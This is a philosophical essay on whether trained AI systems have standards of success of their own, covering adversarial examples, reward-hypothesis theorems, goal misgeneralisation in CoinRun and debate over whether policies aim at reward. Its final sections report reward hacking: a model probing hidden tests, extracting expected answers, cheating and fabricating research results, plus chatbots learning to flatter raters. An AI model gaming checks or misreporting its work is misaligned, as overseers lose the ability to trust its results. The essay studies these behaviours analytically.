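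The LessWrong essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests what a system would have to do for more of its standard to be its own. Its example is a display that shows how much charge is left in a battery. The sensor can't measure the charge directly, only something closer to the sensor. Its reading is about the charge because all the machinery connecting the two is working as intended, and the essay calls the work of this machinery reference maintenance. The title ties autonomy to taking responsibility for that work. People keep that responsibility when a classifier is frozen, since they have to notice when the cameras or the animals have changed and then retrain it.

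### A cat with the label "dog"

Images altered to fool a classifier without looking different to a person are called adversarial examples. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and a network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the network's weights unchanged and calculates how to change each pixel so that the network's loss for the wrong label falls, while keeping the total change very small.

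Many researchers thought adversarial examples resulted from noise. On this view, a network had learned accidental features of its training pictures that didn't help it classify other pictures. This did not explain why pictures made to fool one network so often fooled others, and even received the same wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the faint patterns are good evidence. It defines a feature *f* as any rule that assigns a number to a picture *x*. With two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has given each picture the small change that lowers *y* × *f*(*x*) the most. Suppose that a shape feature and a texture feature both average 0.5, and that the attacker can lower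 the shape feature's average by 0.1 and the texture feature's by 2. The shape feature still averages 0.4, but the texture feature falls to −1.5 and now points to the wrong label, although both were equally useful on ordinary pictures.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between these features, because either one lowers the loss. To find out how useful the fragile ones are, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else was informative. For each picture, they chose a target label, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and stored the altered picture with that label. A picture of a cat might be labeled "dog" even though it still looked like a cat to a person.

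They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
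| Altered pictures, target label fixed by the original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every altered cat has the label "dog", a network that relies on what people can see will learn to call cats dogs, and will then get ordinary cats wrong. The networks in the last row scored 43.7%, where guessing would score about 10%, so they must have learned a good deal from the patterns that people can't see.

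Ilyas and colleagues also took a network trained to resist attacks and built pictures that kept only the features it used. A new network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and much harder to fool. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was again accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. So the networks' vulnerability came from the training data as well as the training method.

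Their explanation doesn't cover every case. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature, and that networks trained on such pictures don't learn to classify ordinary ones. Gabriel Goh found that, with random target labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that had leaked into the altered pictures. Several research groups published comments on the study later in 2019. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and largely extended its results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate dimensions for, so the features overlap.

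### Signal, noise and lens flares

Buckner accepts that the fragile features are not noise, but denies that this makes them real features of pandas or gibbons. They could be artifacts, a term he takes from signal processing. A lens flare, for example, is useful for predicting where the light was, but it is partly a product of the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. Buckner also describes how sunlight flickering through one German forest reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not part of the forest.

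A feature isn't necessarily an artifact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that looks bland to us, and those differences may attract mates. Buckner adds that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. The lens flares in the 2009 *Star Trek* film were not artifacts, because the director wanted them.

He suggests that scientists test doubtful features by intervening on them. Medicine that stops the migraine pattern does not change the forest. By contrast, if changing a fragile feature of a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the feature was real. He concedes that the test may be too strict for some sciences.

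Buckner is more sceptical about adversarial examples themselves. He thinks there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict, because they are usually artificial and exist only to make networks and people disagree. This is right about the nonsense patterns that researchers generate from scratch, but it seems wrong about the panda image. That image began as a photograph of a panda, and retouching it very slightly doesn't turn it into a photograph of something else, just as a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign.

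### Is the wrong label a malfunction?

Suppose a zoo uses an ordinary classifier to name animals, and it labels the altered picture of a panda "gibbon". This is an error given the zoo's purpose, but it is much less clear that any part of the network has malfunctioned. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about this picture, some part of the network responds to a pattern that usually appears in pictures of gibbons. Responding to that pattern is how the part helps the zoo, and it responded to the pattern here. Similarly, a clerk who accepts an excellent forged passport may have done everything her job requires and still have let in the wrong person.

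Training history gives two answers about whether the classifier's state is correct when it responds to the altered panda, just as evolutionary history does for a frog that snaps at a black pellet. On Neander's approach, the state means that the pattern is present, so it is correct. On Millikan's, the state means something like "gibbon", because it was useful in training only when the label was "gibbon". The altered image shows a panda, so the state is false.

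The accounts conflict more sharply over one of the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on altered pictures. Suppose the zoo uses it, and a keeper shows it an altered cat from its training set, which it labels "dog". That was the label in training, and training kept the weights because they produced such answers, so the output is correct by the network's training history but a mistake by the zoo's purpose. Somebody who thinks it is obviously a mistake is applying the zoo's standard, or the standard most people apply to pictures of cats.

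Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people choose which changes to a picture count as small. That explains why the errors surprise us. But the label "gibbon" on an altered photo of a panda is wrong by more than human standards, because the animal was a panda. A creature that could see the added pattern clearly would have the same reason to reject the label. People can be fooled this way too. Buckner describes an altered picture of a cat that people often took for a dog when they saw it only briefly. We call that a mistake without asking whether the cues they relied on were good ones.

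In Nakkiran's examples, by contrast, the network responds to something that doesn't help it classify ordinary pictures, so the response has no function on either account. If superposition is the main cause, the activity for "gibbon" may come from interference between overlapping features. That would be a malfunction, because a part that was supposed to carry information about gibbons would have failed to do so. The same wrong label can therefore result from a faulty part in one network but not in another.

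Engineers can also change the training history. In adversarial training, the program finds the small change to each picture that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to produce the original label for the changed picture. Weights that respond to the fragile patterns raise the loss, so training stops preserving them. If a network trained in this way still calls an altered panda a gibbon, its output is an error by the standard of both its training history and the zoo's purpose. Bringing these two standards into agreement may lead to more mistakes on ordinary photographs, because the fragile patterns had helped the network classify them.

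## Reward as a measure of success

One can mark a classifier's label right or wrong without looking at any other label. To judge a move in a game, one has to consider what it leads to. Reinforcement learning does this with a quantity called the return, which is the total reward from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen by the engineer. If γ is 0.9 and a player earns nothing for two steps and then 10 points, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and value, which is expected return. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans isn't, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

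By this standard, an action is a mistake if some other available action has a higher expected return. Many actions can be mistakes in this sense, but which ones are depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose one route through a game gives 10 points at once and another gives 20 points ten steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later points are worth about 7 now, so waiting is a mistake, but with γ at 0.99 they are worth about 18, so waiting is right. A person playing for the highest score would count all points equally and wait. The discount isn't part of the game, so the game's score doesn't determine whether waiting is a mistake.

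Temporal-difference learning revises a learner's estimates during a game instead of waiting until the end. Haas borrows an example from Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, about a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If she says 90% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, she can lower her Monday forecasts for similar weeks without waiting for Saturday. DQN, the Atari-playing system, revises its estimates of return in the same way, using the error term R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

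For example, DQN might take an action with an estimated value of 4. The action earns no points, but the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate for the first action rises. Over many games, such updates pass credit back to actions taken long before any points arrive, as when credit for opening the door passed back to picking up the key.

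### Goals as well as functions

Butlin argues that learning of this kind gives a whole system goals, whereas supervised learning gives only functions. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. Dretske would count a bird's pecking at a red pellet as an action if the bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, has learned to peck when in that state, and learned this partly because of the correlation. AlexNet, the image classifier, meets the same conditions. Some of its activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and training made that activity produce the output "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet is clearly not an agent, so he concludes that the theory is too permissive.

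Butlin proposes that AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, that is, producing an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture comes next, and its training program compares each output only with the label for that picture. DQN's actions change what appears on the screen, and its learning algorithm credits earlier actions for later rewards. For Butlin, something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a certain kind of learning process. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must function to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. He holds that all and only agents in this sense have goals. Butlin takes the goal to be greater reward, although other researchers deny that trained systems pursue reward.

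*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) counts two different learning algorithms as producing agents. R-Max keeps tables of what each action leads to and searches ahead for the most rewarding sequence, which Butlin says may count as acting for reasons. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that came after each action and favours the actions with the higher averages, without recording which state follows which. Butlin excludes a robot programmed to take the best route through a maze, because it learned nothing.

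Butlin also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. Such a system repeatedly chooses among several machines and learns which pays best, but its choices never change the situation it faces next. Excluding these systems is surprising, since a person who settles on the machine that pays best surely has the goal of winning money. Butlin can accept that, because he says he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. But a bandit system can still make mistakes, by choosing a machine that pays less on average. So Butlin's criterion picks out only the systems for which an action can earn the most points now and still be wrong, not all systems that can make mistakes.

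Researchers call anything that learns from reward an "agent", but the word is poor evidence for Butlin's view. The LessWrong post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were already using the word in 1995, before deep learning, so they did not choose it after studying what training with reward does to a large network. Butlin's argument depends on how the learning algorithm works, not on the word "agent". The argument leaves open what happens inside the network when it chooses a move, which is the post's main subject.

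Since Butlin defines actions by their history, a frozen DQN is still an agent. It can no longer learn, but it moves as it does because it learned from reward in the past. A new DQN that presses buttons at random isn't an agent yet, and becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does. Defining agents by their capacity to learn in this way would reverse both verdicts. Agency could also be defined only by the reasoning that immediately precedes an output. Butlin objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of that, so this definition wouldn't explain the difference between them.

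Butlin's verdict on the supervised mimic, the network that copies a reinforcement learner's moves, is harder to accept. The original makes a move because similar moves led to reward. Butlin says that the mimic doesn't, because reward affected only its training data. But people often learn techniques by imitation. A sailor may learn a knot by copying someone else's hands, without ever seeing the knot hold a boat. Sailors teach that knot because it holds, and if hers slips, it has failed. Butlin can reply that the mimic's training would have preserved a bad move as readily as a good one. That is true if engineers train the mimic on everything the original did. If they train it only on the games the original won, success helps determine what the mimic learns, and it is less clear that its only standard is to match the recorded moves.

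### From next words to long episodes

By Butlin's criterion, a language model that has only been through pre-training has no goals. Its outputs become part of its input in use but not in training, so it never learned to choose words for their effect on what comes next. Butlin adds that a model might learn to consider which words could come later in the sentence, but this wouldn't be agency if it did so only to predict the next word better.

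Sutton went further in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that large language models have no ground truth and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, later replied on the podcast that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts for one token. Patel's reply doesn't give the model goals in Butlin's sense, because a learner with one-step episodes is in the same position as the bandit program. But Sutton's inference also fails, because a heart can do the wrong thing without having goals, and a prediction of the next token can be wrong whether or not the model has a goal.

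The reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026 differ because developers also train them by reward over long episodes. A reasoning model writes text that serves as working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In a common form of this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the learning algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable, including their chains of thought.

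Sripada's 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* gives an example of such working. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, and the question is how many sisters Martin has. The model first writes that there are three girls in total. That sentence earns no reward by itself, but having it in the input makes the model more likely to answer "three". If training made such steps more common because they led to right answers, they are instrumental in the same way as picking up a key in a video game. Like Monte Carlo control, the algorithm doesn't need to represent what each step leads to.

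How soon the reward follows an output depends on what counts as an output. Butlin describes a translation program that compares whole sentences before it outputs one, and he treats each sentence as a single output. If a reasoning model's whole response is likewise a single output, the reward comes immediately after it, and the model is again like the bandit program. If each token is an output, one response may be an episode of thousands of steps. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, and the choice of what to count as an output looks like an example. Counting each token seems better, since the model produces tokens one at a time and the learning algorithm adjusts their probabilities given the text so far.

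This choice makes no difference when a model acts on something outside its own text. For example, a coding agent runs a program's tests, receives an error message and edits the program to fix the error. Running the tests doesn't itself fix the program, but it produces an input that the agent needs for the next step. If developers trained the agent by rewarding it for programs that work, and this training made it more likely to run the tests first, the agent meets Butlin's criterion about as clearly as DQN does.

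Butlin holds that not all of an agent's outputs are actions, and most of what a language model can do comes from pre-training. A model's habit of running tests may come from reward, while its choice of the word "error" over "fault" may only reflect how programmers write. If so, the habit produces actions by Butlin's criterion but the word choice isn't one, even when both appear in the same sentence.

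The mimic also has a real counterpart in small models that developers train, by supervised learning, on the written reasoning of larger models. Developers often keep only the attempts that reached the right answer. On Butlin's view, the large model has a goal and the small one only has the function of reproducing text, even if the two write the same solution. If both habitually repeat a useless check, this view implies that the large model is wasting effort that could have gone towards the answer, while the small one is copying faithfully. I expect few people who use the two models would accept this difference, and they have a reason not to, because the small model's training examples were often chosen for reaching the right answer.

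### What a reward can express

*Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, a 2026 LessWrong post, observes that models have improved steadily at proving theorems and writing code but have lagged at prose and long-term research taste. A program can check a proof, but it is hard to decide what number to give an essay. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that a suitable number always exists. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes it as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

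Whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make it precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences. The preferences are between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

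- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

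The first four conditions are the ones John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for representing preferences by expected utility. With these alone, one can define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history, which is why Bowling and colleagues need the fifth condition.

Some ordinary goals violate these conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness with the example of a walk on the beach and breakfast, which may have no common measure. Someone who can't rank them isn't necessarily indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly better breakfast would lead her to prefer it, but she may still be unable to rank the two.

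Constraints can make preferences violate independence. A taxi company might want the highest fares it can get while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns 20 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 30 but uses 14, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns only 10 and uses 4. Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between A and C earns 15 on average and uses 7 units. Tossing a coin between B and C earns 20 and uses 9. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. These preferences don't seem confused, but no single reward of the kind in the hypothesis captures them.

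Many companies' real goal may be some trade-off between fares and energy, but insisting that this is so in every case makes the hypothesis true by definition. The theorem is also about whether a reward can express preferences that somebody already has. It doesn't show that a system trained on the reward comes to have those preferences.

### Turning the same way twice

A year before that theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows why. A robot passes two junctions, one after the other, whichever way it turns at the first. Its task is to turn the same way at both. Turning left earns *a* at the first junction and *c* at the second, while turning right earns *b* and *d*. The four policies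 have these returns:

| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | *a* + γ*c* | Yes |
| Right, right | *b* + γ*d* | Yes |
| Left, right | *a* + γ*d* | No |
| Right, left | *b* + γ*c* | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose that both acceptable policies are optimal, each with return V. The returns of the unacceptable policies then add up to 2V, and neither can exceed V, so each must equal V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for a case in which the learner must choose a *different* action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns their case into this one.

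The problem remains even if the acceptable policies needn't tie and only have to beat both unacceptable ones. Their returns would have to add up to more than those of the unacceptable policies, which is impossible. An engineer could still get acceptable behaviour from the robot by rewarding left turns, but two right turns would then earn the lowest return, even though they are also acceptable.

Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, no reward did so for some of the sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also showed that even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be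 no single reward that expresses it in both.

Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the fifth condition. At the second junction, a left turn is better than a right if the first turn was left, and worse if the first turn was right. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it. The problem disappears if the state at the second junction records the first turn, because the engineer can then reward matching turns directly.

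Another solution is to use a reward made up of several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind characterises it. For the junctions, ignoring the discount, one score could give +1 for a left turn at the first junction and −1 for a left turn at the second, and another score could do the opposite. The acceptable policies are then exactly those for which neither total is negative. However, as Bowling and colleagues note, such a goal breaks at least one of their conditions.

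The two-junction problem matters less for reasoning models than it may seem. A language model's input normally includes what it has already written, and developers often score the whole attempt, so the reward can depend on whether an early step matches a later one. Doubts about completeness and independence remain because they don't come from a lack of memory.

### Whose standard is it?

Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a way of expressing a task, not as the task itself. In their example, Alice has a task in mind and designs a reward to get Bob, the learner, to do it. Haas says much the same about machine learning, where the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the system should achieve. This makes reward look like an imposed standard, since Alice chose it and could have chosen another.

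A number can be used to grade a system without having shaped it. If a magazine ranked Atari players by how few buttons they press, the ranking wouldn't change DQN, but DQN would have learned to play differently if its engineers had subtracted a point for each press during training. This difference remains after the network is frozen, because the game score still helps explain how DQN plays and the magazine's ranking doesn't. So the reward used in training meets the mild reading of ownership in the same way that a selected function does. It doesn't meet the strict reading, because DQN gains nothing from a high score beyond the score itself.

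Bowling and colleagues do allow for subjective goals, which they contrast with the objective goals of a designer. A goal is subjective in their sense if the agent could calculate the reward from its own observations, as DQN could by reading the score on the screen. But being able to calculate the reward does not mean the agent set the standard, just as a student who can calculate her mark from the examiner's marking scheme did not write the scheme.

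Temporal-difference learning adds a modest kind of self-evaluation, because the algorithm corrects one of the system's estimates by comparing it with another. Rafiee and Sutton would still ask where the criteria came from, and a DQN stops making these comparisons once its weights are frozen. *Three Dogmas*, by Abel and colleagues, observes that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so it's hard to say what would make a reward the agent's own.

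Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, look for a standard besides reward. They consider cases where an agent can't act well on what it currently observes, so it has to organise its surroundings first. For example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes the address of a museum in a notebook, and skilled Tetris players turn the falling pieces on the screen although they could turn them in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues hold that such behaviour aims at coherence, a good fit between agent and surroundings, and that this aim is constitutive rather than instrumental. One of their arguments is that standard algorithms struggle to learn such behaviour from a reward that arrives much later. That seems right, but it shows only that reward can be a poor signal to learn from. If the man writes down the wrong address, the obvious problem is still an instrumental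 one, that he won't get to the museum.

Nobody gives animals points, so the question for them is where their own standard of success comes from. Haas describes what Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple is just another sensory observation, so the animal itself must somehow assign it a value. Evolved mechanisms may do this for food and water, and people may also measure their progress towards goals they have set, such as getting married. Amitai Shenhav of UC Berkeley appeals to feelings. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) summarizes his view with the example of a chicken that crosses the road because it expects to feel better on the other side.

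De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that such proposals use reward both to update an agent's estimates and as the thing the agent is trying to get. Innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to update estimates. But if they were also what people were trying to get, science and love would be only means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, are better candidates for what people are trying to get. But if people acquire goals by learning, that learning already needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

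His solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The agent aims at basic value, so pressing the button only gives it misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

De Font-Reaulx's proposal would allow a reward to be wrong. Suppose a bug in a game adds 1,000 points whenever the player walks into a wall. On the usual view, the reward is also the target, so a system that has learned to walk into the wall is doing what it should. If the points were only evidence of something else, the system could be making a mistake even while getting a record score. But the proposal is about minds that represent basic value, and DQN estimates future points. The designer's intention could serve as the missing target, but then the standard is again a deployment function.

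Even an agent of the kind he describes can't correct every misleading signal. Under his conditions, temporal-difference learning still reaches the right estimates if the signal is right on average for each step, but not if it is systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food. The same is true of people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Occasional accidental high scores for bad answers can average out, but if raters regularly prefer flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter, and nothing in its history of reward makes the flattery a mistake.

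## When the learned goal differs from the reward

A policy's learned goal is the outcome it steers towards, and training with a reward doesn't guarantee that this outcome is the reward itself. For example, a chatbot that flatters because its raters liked flattery may be aiming at high ratings, trying to please whoever it is talking to, or just paying compliments out of habit. Any of these would have earned the same reward. If the learned goal differs from the reward, a single action can succeed by one and fail by the other.

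### What reward does to a policy

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting a well-trained reinforcement learning system to have reward as its goal. People often expect this because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the resulting policy may steer towards something else.

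His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. After the system takes action *a* in state *s*, the simplest version makes this update:

new weights = old weights + η *G* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gave the action, and *G* is the return that followed. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return affects how far the weights move. Suppose a tidying robot picks up a piece of rubbish with probability 1/(1 + e^−*w*), where *w* is a single weight that starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. If η is 0.1, a return of 10 raises it to about 0.62, and a return of 5 raises it to about 0.56. The robot never receives the return as an input and only becomes more likely to pick up rubbish.

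In Turner's example, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that were active, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the system later learns that the button causes these updates and is able to press it, Turner sees no reason why it would. Pressing the button once would make the system more likely to press it again, but training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, because the system made none of its earlier decisions in order to get the button pressed.

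Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone for whom cocaine was rewarding enough would cross the world to get it. But they assume that the learner keeps returning to every possible situation. A robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself, and real learners never try most of the things they could do.

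Turner allows that reward can become a system's aim. If someone buys a pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought too, and she becomes a little more like a person who seeks reward for its own sake. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He claims that training doesn't produce such systems by default.

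### Would training favour reward seekers?

Critics replied that it would, at least in systems that understand their situation well. A policy of doing whatever will probably bring reward gets at least as much reward as a policy of completing the task, and it gets more whenever something other than completing the task would be rewarded more highly. Training should therefore shift the weights towards the reward-seeking policy.

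Turner's supporters answer that training for reward equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earned points exactly when rubbish reached the bin, a robot that aimed at the bin would earn as much as one that aimed at the points. This holds only if the match is exact. If the sensor in the bin also gives points for an empty bag, a robot that aims at points will drop in empty bags as soon as it understands the sensor, while a robot that aims to tidy up will not. Turner's argument is most convincing when the reward tracks the task closely, or when the learner never comes across a gap between them. A robot that finds the gap during training will learn to drop empty bags, though it may only have learned a new habit and still not aim at points.

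Turner's argument also depends on the algorithm, and in 2023 he added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods and similar ones. DQN takes the action with the highest estimated return, so it is more natural to say that it aims at reward. But even DQN chooses actions using estimates rather than the reward itself, and those estimates may be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings.

Turner also points to humans, who mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating the reward circuits in their brains. This is weaker evidence, because a brain does much more than search for rewarding behaviour.

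Other critics said that a reinforcement learning agent maximises reward by definition. This confuses the algorithm with the policy it trains. Engineers design the algorithm to change the policy in ways that increase reward, but the resulting policy may steer towards something else. Experiments can help to determine what it steers towards.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments use CoinRun, a simple video game. Its designers wrote in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the goal of each level is to collect its single coin. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and obstacles between them kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns reward. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or runs out of time.

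In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new surroundings the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what earned reward in training. If the agent had run into the first obstacle, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

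Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a system's path. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some goal from a list, and the other treats it as a device with a fixed set of responses to what is in front of it. By their definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the agent explanation. They tried this on simulated paths in a grid world, where the possible goals were the squares of the grid. A path that led straight to where the goal used to be was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route was slightly more probable under the device explanation. Like other ways of inferring goals from behaviour, this method needs somebody to supply the list of possible goals.

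The number of coins an agent collects is poor evidence of its goal. A later study named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training to test its own remedy. The ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The ordinary agent didn't seek out the coin and got it only when the coin was in its path.

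Collecting the coin earns the reward and ends the level. An agent whose learned goal is to reach the right-hand end therefore fails at that goal if it bumps into a coin halfway.

### To the wall or through it

The agent may have learned to reach the end of the level, to head for the wall there, or just to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

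The training method behind this result uses two networks. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates the return from each position, which helps to train the actor. Although the networks share most of their layers, the actor moved right while the critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the wall. The presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those estimates, even though the reward had come from the coin. Going through the wall was a success if the learned goal is where the system steers, but a mistake if the goal is whatever the system's own estimates rank highest.

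Small changes to training make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

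A goal can also misgeneralise when it was useful in training only as a means to reward. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

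### Passing the check without doing the task

The CoinRun agent gets a low reward because it pursues a different goal. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Recent language models have many opportunities to do this because developers often train and test them on programming tasks that another program grades.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol used its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave details of the expected answer.

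METR's scores weren't used to update Sol's weights, so strictly they weren't reward. But a developer could use the same kind of check to provide the reward in training, and the coding model in the table is assumed to have been trained this way.

| Behaviour | By reward | By designers' intention | By learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | Failure | Failure | Success, if the goal is to move right |
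| The CoinRun agent bumps into the coin halfway | Success | Success | Failure, if the goal is to reach the end |
| A coding model finds the expected answer in hidden code and submits it | Success, if the check accepts it | Failure | Success if the goal is to pass the check, failure if it is to solve the problem |

The last entry is the hardest to fill in. Finding out what goal a coding model has learned would require a test like the moved coin, in which solving the problem and passing the check require different actions and the model detects this difference.

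### What models write about their graders

There is now good evidence that language models take account of how people test them. METR found a good deal of reasoning about the test environment in Sol's chain of thought. In its system card, which reports its tests of the model, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). According to a later OpenAI card, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

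This weakens one part of Turner's case. His robot had no thoughts about the button while its habits were forming, so the updates couldn't strengthen any. But a language model is trained on text about exams, graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins. If it considers what the checker will accept while solving a problem, and the checker accepts its answer, the update can strengthen that way of thinking from the start.

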